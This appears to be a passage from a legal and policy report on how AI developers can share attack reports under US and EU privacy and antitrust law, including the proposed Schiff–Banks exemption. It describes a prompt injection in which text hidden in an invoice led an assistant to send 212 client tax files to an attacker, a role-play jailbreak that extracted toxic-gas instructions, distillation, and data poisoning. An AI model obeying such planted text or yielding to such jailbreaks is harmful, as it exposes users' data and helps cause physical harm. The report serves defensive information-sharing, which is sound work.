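| The hidden text, which mentions the employee by name | The text may stay, with an invented name | Evidence that the attacker had researched the target |
| The assistant's summary of other emails, including one about a colleague's illness | Must go | A way to check whether another email affected the assistant |
| The 212 file names, which contain clients' names | The names must go; write "212 client tax files" | The ability to tell which clients the theft affected |
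| The web address that received the files | May stay | Nothing |
| The model version and the fix | May stay | Nothing |

A company can usually leave the sender's address in a report even if it belongs to an innocent person whose account the attacker hijacked. DHS and DOJ give the example of a hijacked account at a large corporation, where other companies need the exact address to spot the phishing emails.

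A competitor loses little from these changes. Invented names are better than gaps, since a gap may change how a model responds. Gill and colleagues replace details such as a customer's name with labels such as "PERSON", which keeps the structure of the sentence. Before sending the report, the developer should check that the edited invoice still works as an attack on the old version of the assistant.

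The jailbreak report is harder to redact because the jailbreak may depend on the whole role-play, which ran over several evenings and included details about the divorce. If it fails without those details, an engineer can write a new role-play that uses the same technique with an invented character. The competitor then gets a working test without any of the subscriber's words.

Rewriting a user's messages reduces the risk under the Stored Communications Act but may not remove it. As Pfefferkorn notes, the law defines "contents" to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which could cover a close paraphrase or a summary. Describing the technique in general terms is safer than recounting what one user said.

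According to the National Law Review, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objection to handing over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a lawsuit, partly because the logs would be de-identified and covered by a protective order. But OpenAI was under a court order, so the ruling does not show that a developer may voluntarily share similar logs with a competitor.

### Hashes, fingerprints and summaries

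Companies that exchange information on malware often share hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its code. A recipient can search its records for the code without seeing the original file, which works well when attackers send identical files to many victims.

Prompts are easy to vary. Changing "grandmother" to "aunt" or adding a comma changes the hash completely, but the jailbreak may work just as well. Exact hashes are therefore useful mainly for prompts that people copy unchanged, such as a template from a forum.

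Hashes also protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match among the shared hashes. This matters in the distillation case, where developers might exchange hashed email addresses or card numbers to find the accounts they have in common.

BinaryShield is an attempt to recognise attacks by their meaning. It replaces personal details with labels, then calculates an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts get similar lists. It reduces each number to a single bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise, and flips some of the bits at random. Each bit keeps its true value with probability

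p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where a lower α gives more privacy and less accuracy. At α = 2, the setting in the main comparison, p is about 0.88, so about 92 bits in a 768-bit fingerprint change. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, so a recipient can still recognise a match by counting the differences.

Gill and colleagues compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that gives similar codes to similarly worded texts. They had GPT-4o reword known attacks and measured how well each method matched the new versions to the originals. An exact hash would have matched none of the reworded prompts. BinaryShield and SimHash were both almost perfect when GPT-4o replaced ten words or fewer. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77, where 1 means no missed or false matches.

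Attacks made up half of the pairs in that test, far more than in ordinary traffic. In a more realistic test, the researchers hid attacks among as many as 100,000 prompts, most of them from real conversations. BinaryShield's accuracy was 79.2 percent, about 93 percent of the accuracy of full embeddings.

The privacy of these fingerprints is less certain. The mathematical guarantee applies to each bit separately, and two prompts may differ in hundreds of bits, so the guarantee for a whole prompt is weak. Someone who guesses what a user wrote can also fingerprint the guess and compare the result with the shared fingerprint, just as a legitimate recipient would.

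Recovering unknown text is harder, but researchers have done it with full embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47.4 percent of short health-related instructions exactly from one commercial model's embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) challenges the assumption that adding simple random noise prevents such attacks. Full embeddings hold much more detail than BinaryShield's bits, so these results do not show that anyone can reverse its fingerprints, but they are a good reason to test the fingerprints before treating them as anonymous.

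| What the developer shares | Does it expose the user's words? | Can it reveal reworded attacks? | Can the recipient test its own model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Yes | Yes, with the recipient's own tools | Yes |
| Redacted or rewritten prompt | Few or none | Yes, with the recipient's own tools | Yes, if the attack still works |
| Exact hash | No, but others can check guesses | No | Only if it finds the same prompt in its logs |
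| BinaryShield fingerprint | Not directly, but others can check guesses | Usually | Only if it finds a similar prompt in its logs |
| Written summary | Depends on the detail | Yes, with human judgement | Only after recreating the attack |

A competitor that has not yet seen the role-play cannot use a fingerprint of it to fix its model in advance. The developer could circulate fingerprints widely and send a rewritten prompt only to the few engineers who need to test it. Gekker and colleagues favour a similar combination of anonymisation, aggregation and access controls.

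### Personal data from Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the personal data of the developer's chat subscribers in Europe, regardless of what the 2015 Act allows. The GDPR may also apply to the German clients' tax files if the Ohio firm offers its services in Germany.

Under the GDPR, the developer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. The most likely one is "legitimate interests" in Article 6(1)(f). The sharing must be necessary for a legitimate interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Recital 49, in the regulation's preamble, accepts network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". It mentions public authorities, computer emergency response teams, and providers of communications and security services. An AI developer does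 not clearly fall into any of these groups, but it can still argue that it has the same interest.

Recital 49 is about attacks on systems and data, so it supports the prompt-injection report better than the jailbreak report. For the jailbreak report, the developer could argue that preventing poisonings is itself a legitimate interest. In either case, the developer would struggle to show that a competitor needs people's names to fix a model, so the raw log would probably fail this test, while the redacted report would probably pass.

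The GDPR is stricter than the 2015 Act in several ways. It protects personal data even if the developer has not noticed that the data is personal. Health data needs a further justification under Article 9, which does not list legitimate interests, so a European subscriber's remarks about medication should stay out of the report. Article 10 restricts data on criminal offences, which makes it riskier to name an attacker. If the GDPR covers the accounting firm's files, the developer is normally a "processor" that handles them on the firm's instructions, and it takes on greater responsibility if it shares them for its own purposes.

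Replacing names with codes may help. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify anyone from it. The ruling is less useful for the distillation report, because competitors would want to match the account codes to their own customers. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act did not change these rules. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

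Sending the data from Europe to the United States requires a further legal mechanism. A European subsidiary can send personal data to an American company that has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. For other recipients, companies usually sign standard contractual clauses that the Commission has approved.

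The framework is for companies, so CISA cannot join it, and the GDPR's exceptions for public-interest transfers are too narrow for routine reports. The DHS channel gives the best protection under American law but may be the hardest to use for European data. The developer can avoid the problem by removing the personal data before the report leaves Europe.

### Illegal and dangerous content

Some attacks make a model produce material that a company cannot lawfully share, even with all names removed. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute or possess child sexual abuse material and has no general exception for security research. A developer that finds such an image should report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse, and the Stored Communications Act permits that disclosure. The image should never appear in an attack report. The 2015 Act would not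 protect a company that included it, because other developers need to know how the attacker got past the filter, and the image is not necessary to explain that.

The prompt is also dangerous because it could help someone else produce the same material. A developer should describe the technique only in general terms, and only to the people who will fix the weakness. Hashes can identify copies of known images, but a model can generate a new image each time.

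The law on weapons-related output is less absolute. A safety team can generally tell another company that a model explained how to make a poison. But export controls cover some technical details, and can apply even when an American company shares them with a foreign engineer inside the United States. Some information about nuclear weapons is classified no matter who writes it.

The developer has already removed the chemistry from the jailbreak report. The competitor can still test the role-play, but it cannot judge how dangerous the model's original answer was, because models sometimes give confident-sounding instructions that would not work. A qualified chemist could grade the answer, and the developer could share the grade. If the competitor disagrees, an independent expert could read the answer at the developer's office so that no copy has to leave.

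## Antitrust limits on what AI companies may tell each other

A developer may hesitate to send an attack report to the companies that could use it best, even after removing the personal data, because those companies are its competitors. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and the penalties are severe, but it rarely prohibits one company from describing an attack to another. Most of the risk comes from what the companies then agree to do together.

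### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements between separate parties, so a developer that decides on its own to block a reseller or postpone a model does not violate it, even if its competitors independently decide the same.

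Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff does not have to prove that such an agreement harmed the market, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects on competition, under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then offer a justification, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Most plaintiffs fail to show the harm, so a company's lawyers care a great deal about which test a court would apply.

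Antitrust violations can be crimes, but prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for conduct such as price-fixing and bid-rigging. An AI developer is more likely to face a civil lawsuit. A private plaintiff that wins such a suit recovers three times its losses plus legal fees.

### How courts treat information exchange

An exchange of information can be evidence that competitors secretly agreed on something else, such as a price, but it can also be unlawful without that agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to particular customers. A few sellers dominated the market, and the Supreme Court held that the exchange violated section 1 of the Sherman Act because it tended to keep prices stable.

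In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Court said that exchanges of prices and other information among competitors can sometimes make a market more efficient. Courts therefore do not condemn all such exchanges, but look at the structure of the market and at what the companies tell each other. Current prices, costs and future plans are the riskiest to share, especially when there are few sellers. The small number of leading AI developers counts against them, but attack text hidden in an invoice does not reveal a developer's future prices.

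An older case involved information more like an attack report. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers guaranteed a price for the cement that a particular construction project needed. Some contractors signed contracts with several manufacturers for the same project, then took the extra cement if the market price rose. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to catch such contractors, and also circulated the names of customers who were late in paying. The Supreme Court found no violation because companies could share information to protect themselves from fraud, and nobody had proved that the manufacturers agreed on how to treat the customers they named.

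A sharing group can also create antitrust risk by excluding competitors. The Supreme Court held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) that a news cooperative could not let its members block their own rivals from joining. A start-up that cannot join the Frontier Model Forum might argue that members' models are safer because members receive warnings that the start-up does not. It would have to show that its exclusion harmed competition, which would be difficult if it could get similar warnings elsewhere. The Forum can reduce the risk by admitting members on published, security-related criteria.

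### Why safety is a limited defence

Under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a court is unlikely to accept an agreement between developers that makes the public safer by reducing competition. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners and make bridges and buildings more dangerous.

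The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and a company cannot defend one by arguing that competition is itself harmful. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

Safety is still relevant. A developer that learns about a prompt injection can improve its assistant and compete harder for customers who care about security. It can present that as a benefit to competition, because customers get a better product and every company remains free to set its own prices and release dates. But it cannot argue that models are so dangerous that companies should compete less to release them.

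The ruling has critics, since competition can make some products less safe. But it protects the public from companies that misuse safety arguments. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that encloses electrical wiring, recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They said plastic conduit was dangerous, and they also stood to lose sales to it.

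### Describing an attack, blocking a customer and delaying a release

The table compares three things that developers might do after one of them discovers an attack.

| What the companies do | What they restrict | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the attack to each other | Nothing, if each company decides how to respond | Low |
| Agree to block the same customer | Whom each company will serve | High if the customer has few good alternatives |
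| Agree to delay a release | When customers can buy a new product | Highest |

A description becomes riskier if the sender proposes a joint response. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them on each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had discussed the plan with each other, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the plan required the others to join.

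The employee's covering note in the distillation case resembles that letter. If the developer sends it to five competitors and all five drop the reseller within a week, the reseller has good evidence of an agreement. Without the note, each competitor could say it read the data and decided on its own. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), companies that merely behave alike do not violate section 1.

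**An agreement to block a customer** is a group boycott. Courts used to condemn boycotts almost automatically under the per se rule, but the Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A plaintiff who relies on it generally has to show that the group has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete. Leading AI developers might meet that test if they blocked a reseller whose customers want the most capable models. The developers would reply that the reseller could offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

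The most awkward precedent for AI developers is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), in which dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked cheap copies of their designs. The designers said they were only protecting themselves from piracy. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful, and said it would have been unlawful even if every state had made the copying illegal. A joint refusal by AI developers to serve a reseller because it helps somebody copy their models looks much the same. The developers could point out that the distillers used false accounts, and that later courts have been more willing to consider a boycott's justification, but the case makes it dangerous to justify a boycott by the copying alone.

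**An agreement to delay a release** limits output, one of the things the per se rule exists to prevent. Suppose the Texas subscriber's role-play also works on a model that a competitor plans to release next week. The competitor is free to postpone the release on its own. But if the two companies promise each other not to release new models until both have solved the problem, they have agreed to sell less for a time. Under *Professional Engineers*, they would struggle to justify that agreement by citing the danger of the gas.

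A useful research programme can lead to the same problem. In 1969, American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that they used joint work on pollution controls to delay installing them. An agreement among AI companies to keep a weakness secret until everyone has fixed it is much safer, because it restricts what they publish rather than what they sell.

### The exemption in the 2015 Act

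Section 104(e) of the 2015 Act gives developers more certainty about sharing. As codified in the U.S. Code, it says that two or more private entities do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. Section 106(b) already bars lawsuits over protected sharing, but section 104(e) also rules out criminal antitrust charges because the exchange is no longer a violation.

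The exemption also covers state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones, because the U.S. Code includes them in its definition of "antitrust laws". If a stricter state law restricts sharing that the Act authorises, the developer can argue that section 108(k) overrides it.

Under Section 108(e), in the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation or boycotts. It also does not permit companies to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". An agreement to delay a release is very hard to fit within the exemption because the companies would have to tell each other their release plans, even if they called the delay "assistance" against a threat.

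The boycott exclusion is harder to apply, because companies share malicious IP addresses so that others will block them. Congress would have little reason to encourage that sharing and then treat the blocking as a boycott. A sensible reading is that each recipient may use an indicator to protect its own systems, but companies may not agree with each other to refuse a customer's business. An agreement to close obviously fraudulent accounts falls between these cases. A developer could call that mitigation, but it gains little from the agreement, since each company already has good reason to close such accounts.

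Section 104(e)(2) also requires that the companies exchange the information to help prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity *threat*. Elsewhere in the Act, a vulnerability is often enough. A developer that shares a red team's finding can probably say that it is preventing a future threat. But for the toxic-gas jailbreak, it would have to explain what threat to a computer system it hopes to prevent.

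If the Act lapses, the exemption no longer covers new exchanges. A lapse matters less for antitrust than for privacy, because ordinary antitrust law already permits most technical warnings.

### The three sample reports under antitrust law

The **prompt-injection report** carries the least risk. The hidden text, the attacker's web address and the fix are technical information, which section 104(e) covers. The developer should leave out commercial details that engineers don't need, such as what the accounting firm pays or which features will ship in the next update. If several developers then want to require every assistant to ask before sending files, they would be setting a common standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. The standard would be easier to defend if the process were open and companies remained free to adopt something safer.

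The jailbreak report is probably lawful even if section 104(e) does not cover it, because a competitor learns how to make its model refuse the jailbreak and neither company gets help raising prices. The risk would grow if the developer also sent the subscriber's email address and asked others to ban him. Losing one customer would hardly affect the market, but the request would make the report a proposal for a joint refusal to deal, not just a technical warning.

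The distillation report is the hardest case. *Cement Manufacturers* supports sharing evidence of false accounts and shared payment cards, because the purpose is to detect fraud. But the 3,000 account identifiers might count as a customer list, which section 108(e) excludes. The developer can reply that Congress was concerned about lists that help competitors divide or poach customers, and that no competitor wants these accounts as customers. That argument would not cover the reseller's several hundred ordinary customers, so the developer should remove them from the report, along with the reseller's discount, which is price information.

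The suspected company is a competitor, so naming it is riskier than naming an ordinary thief. The developer could say how confident it is and why, and let each recipient check its own logs. It should leave out the employee's covering note and have a lawyer talk to the employee, because an email already sent inside the company can still become evidence.

### What government guidance adds

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission addressed cybersecurity before Congress did, issuing their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* in April 2014. The agencies said antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. They would normally apply the rule of reason, considering why the companies were sharing, what kind of information they exchanged and whether the exchange was likely to harm competition. Their examples of low-risk information were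 a malware signature and the source address of an attack that floods a system with traffic.

The statement relied on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry. The Institute had proposed an exchange of security practices and information about vulnerabilities, and expected to add data on live attacks later. The Department had no objection, because the Institute would keep the discussions to security and bar talk of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The Department also thought the programme might help competition by making security cheaper. An AI developer could copy these rules, though a ban on discussing future products would make it awkward to share a jailbreak that engineers find in an unreleased model.

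The agencies also noted that in a 1998 letter about fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, the Department had said it would be concerned if companies used the work as a cover for agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers. Under that reasoning, the 2014 statement supports sharing the data in the distillation report but not the proposed boycott.

The 2014 statement does not bind courts, and Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that it provides no safe harbour or protection from liability. It describes how two federal agencies expected to use their own powers. A reseller or a state attorney general can still sue, and the possibility of triple damages makes those lawsuits a serious concern even for a company that has nothing to fear from the FTC.

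The statement's foundations have also weakened, because it took much of its framework from the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. As Pillsbury explains, the guidelines included "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. According to Mondaq, the agencies said that the case law had since evolved and that the guidelines relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

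AI developers probably lost less than this suggests. The main safety zone covered only collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, so the Forum's six members would have had trouble qualifying. It never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The case law on information exchange remains in force. Still, in-house lawyers could once show engineers a government document that explained how to collaborate lawfully, and now they have to work out the answer from court decisions.

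In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Justice Department (2026) set an April 24 deadline for comments and said it was considering guidance built on the old guidelines. The agencies had not released a draft when they opened the inquiry, according to Wiley Rein's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still in progress in July.

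A company that wants an answer sooner can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Schnabel and Crane object in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that both procedures often take months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that works today. The delay is a good reason not to request a letter for each attack, but a weaker objection to asking once about a permanent programme, as the Electric Power Research Institute did. A letter could approve the kinds of information that the Forum's members exchange and the safeguards they use, though it would not bind private plaintiffs either.

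### Distillation as a case study

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked distillation through the Forum, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). They would work together to detect distillation campaigns and report on them publicly. FDD thought the companies would need more explicit government oversight to go further.

At a House subcommittee hearing two months later, Representative Vince Fong asked what the United States should do about the spread of Chinese models. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, turned to distillation and said that, because of antitrust law, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). The members had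 not discussed how to counter distillation.

Meserole's remark is the best public evidence that antitrust concerns affect sharing about attacks on AI models, because it comes from someone who runs the exchange and describes a particular subject that members avoided. The remark was brief, and Meserole did not say what the lawyers objected to or what members would have done with more freedom. Meserole's prepared testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), does not contain the remark.

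The distinction between identifying and countering distillation roughly follows the law. To identify a campaign, companies can compare account indicators, network origins and patterns of use, much as the cement makers compared contracts. Countering it covers a wider range of conduct:

- One developer could explain how it hides a model's internal reasoning or spots linked accounts. This is technical advice, and *Professional Engineers* is no obstacle to it.
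- Several developers could adopt the same identity checks for resellers. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask whether the checks kept out legitimate businesses.
- They could all refuse to serve a suspected distiller, which would be a boycott.
- They could agree to give new models only to trusted customers at first, so that a distiller could not switch to whichever company released widely. Schnabel and Crane discuss this option and warn that it could resemble a restriction on output, and so might be illegal per se.

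Members who avoided the whole subject were therefore more cautious than the law seems to require, though their lawyers had reasons for caution. The companies are large, some of the suspected distillers compete with them, and a discussion of detection can easily turn to which customers everyone should drop. Members could discuss at least the first item on the list if they kept the agenda to technical methods and had an antitrust lawyer in the room.

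Section 104(e) is least dependable for distillation, because it is doubtful that copying a model through its ordinary answers is a cybersecurity threat. The Schiff–Banks bill, which appeared in July, would create a separate exemption. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but Schnabel and Crane, writing after the bill appeared, found that the antitrust agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security.

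### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It applies to American companies too if their coordination may affect trade between member states. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The 2015 Act provides no defence under Article 101, and the European Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

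Sharing a technical description of a prompt injection should cause little trouble under Article 101. But companies need to be careful about what else they discuss, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a violation.

Companies can break antitrust law by agreeing on technical matters. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as common quality standards for the cleaning fluid. AI developers could likewise share the details of a jailbreak, but agreeing not to build stronger protection than one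 another would risk breaking antitrust law.

### Whether companies need an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers do not work together more on security. Legal analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case, so a researcher who wants to warn a counterpart at another company has to wait for approval from a lawyer, who has little to gain by giving it. Start-ups have fewer lawyers to ask. Schnabel and Crane cite employees of leading developers who, in off-the-record meetings, often blamed the lack of cooperation on their in-house lawyers' concerns. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that even an unfounded fear can deter companies, and quotes Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

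Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law to change. Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill. They acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help its competitors can cite antitrust law as a more respectable reason, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason matters more. Their claim that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation is also overstated, since Forum members had at least begun to discuss how to identify it.

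Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies, according to the summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The case law supports that view for technical warnings.

Regulators have been sceptical of broader requests. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for competitors to be allowed to coordinate it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports Ferguson's response that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation. He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies cooperate.

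Others have made similar criticisms. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A senior American official had earlier been more receptive, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

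The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute.

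These opinions are easy to misapply to attack reports. The Chamber asked about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about sharing data on attacks. A lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI isn't about sharing attack data either. It alleges that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit shows that customers can bring an antitrust claim without waiting for a federal agency, and it may make a developer's lawyers more cautious about all contact with competitors.

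If small companies can join the exchange, Ferguson's objection has less force against sharing attack data, which can help them protect their models. His dissent from the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines suggests that he may be more receptive to guidance than to an exemption. New guidance that used a jailbreak and a distillation campaign as examples would probably remove much of companies' hesitation about describing attacks. Guidance could not protect developers that agree to boycott a reseller or delay a release, because private plaintiffs could still sue them under the Sherman Act unless Congress changed the law.

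## The proposed antitrust exemption for AI security risks

The main proposal to change antitrust law for AI developers is the Schiff–Banks bill, S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. It contains two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks and help each other deal with them, and the second would let them agree to delay or limit the release of a model. The first would mostly clarify the law, because companies can probably send each other most technical warnings already. The second would change the law, since courts might now treat an agreement to delay a release as illegal per se.

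### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies to an AI system's potential to do or suffer any of the following:

1. A covered nation, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, trains or deploys the AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. The covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
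2. The AI substantially helps somebody develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. It disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
4. It substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its user or a government body to monitor, control or shut it down.
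5. It improves itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
6. It is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of the first five outcomes, or that benefits a covered nation or an entity such a nation owns, controls or directs.

Because the list includes the word "potential", a developer does not have to wait for an attack. If its red team finds that a model can help design a dangerous virus, that capability is a covered risk even if the team did not defeat any safeguards. The 2015 Act does not cover such a finding.

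"Unauthorized access" includes unauthorised use. The bill gives three examples: copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), querying a model systematically to distil it, and compromising a model or its training data. The last example would help against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that a developer later uses for training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

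The definition also settles a question that the 2015 Act leaves open. Distillation through ordinary accounts would count as unauthorised access even if nobody broke into a system, and the bill has no exclusion for breaches of consumer terms. The bill does not explain what makes a use "unauthorized", so developers would presumably point to their terms of service.

### What a company would have to prove

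A company that shares information must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, such as by identifying, testing or investigating it. The bill does not define good faith. It defines "exclusive" loosely enough to let an "insubstantial part" of the action serve another purpose.

That leeway matters for distillation because a developer that stops a Chinese company from copying its model protects its own revenue as well as national security. If a court treated protecting revenue as a separate purpose, few distillation reports would qualify. It would make more sense for the court to ask what each part of the report is for. Account patterns help recipients find the campaign, whatever the sender gains from sharing them, but a page on the reseller's prices doesn't.

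Recipients must also use the information only for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill gives no examples of these controls, but a competitor that receives reports could send them only to its security team, record who opens them, and keep them away from staff who set prices or plan products. A recipient that neglected these duties would lose its own exemption. The sender would apparently keep its exemption, though it would struggle to prove good faith if it knew that the competitor's sales team read all the reports.

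The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the company has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the required purpose. A judge usually cannot accept such a defence until both sides have gathered evidence. If the reseller sued over the distillation report, it could demand the developer's internal messages, including the employee's covering note. Under section 106(b) of the 2015 Act, by contrast, a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over protected sharing. The bill would therefore improve a developer's chances of winning an antitrust suit more than its chances of ending one early, and the cost of defending a suit is one of in-house lawyers' main worries.

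Companies that want to delay or limit a model must first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and there is no waiting period, so two developers could file a notice and postpone their releases the same day. This would be useful if the same dangerous jailbreak worked on both models. But the bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require companies to report when the risk has passed.

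Despite the exemption, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. Suppose American developers jointly held back models that are good at finding software flaws. The Attorney General could object that defenders would lack those tools while attackers used a foreign model. But if the companies met the bill's tests, the Attorney General could not stop a delay merely because customers paid more or waited longer.

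### The three sample reports under the bill

The prompt-injection report may not qualify for the exemption. The hidden text compromises the assistant's security, so it probably counts as unauthorised access, but the access must also create another listed risk or serve a covered nation. The theft of 212 tax files from an accounting firm does not obviously do either. The developer would have a better case if hospitals or power companies used the same assistant, or if the attacker worked for Russian intelligence. When the developer sends the report, though, it knows only an email address and a web address.

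The developer could also rely on the fourth risk, because an assistant that follows instructions in an attacker's hidden text is no longer fully under its user's control. Unlike the first and third risks, the fourth does not require a threat to national security or public safety. If a court accepted this argument, nearly every prompt injection would qualify. A court might well reject it, because the loss of control must be substantial and the accounting firm could still switch the assistant off. The uncertainty matters little to the developer while the 2015 Act is in force, since that Act's antitrust exemption already covers the report.

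A jailbreak that helps somebody build a biological weapon clearly fits the second risk, and so does one that produces malware for a serious cyberattack. Whether the toxic-gas jailbreak fits is less certain, because the bill does not define "chemical weapon". In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply a chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a former friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". A gas that could kill a crowd is much closer to that meaning.

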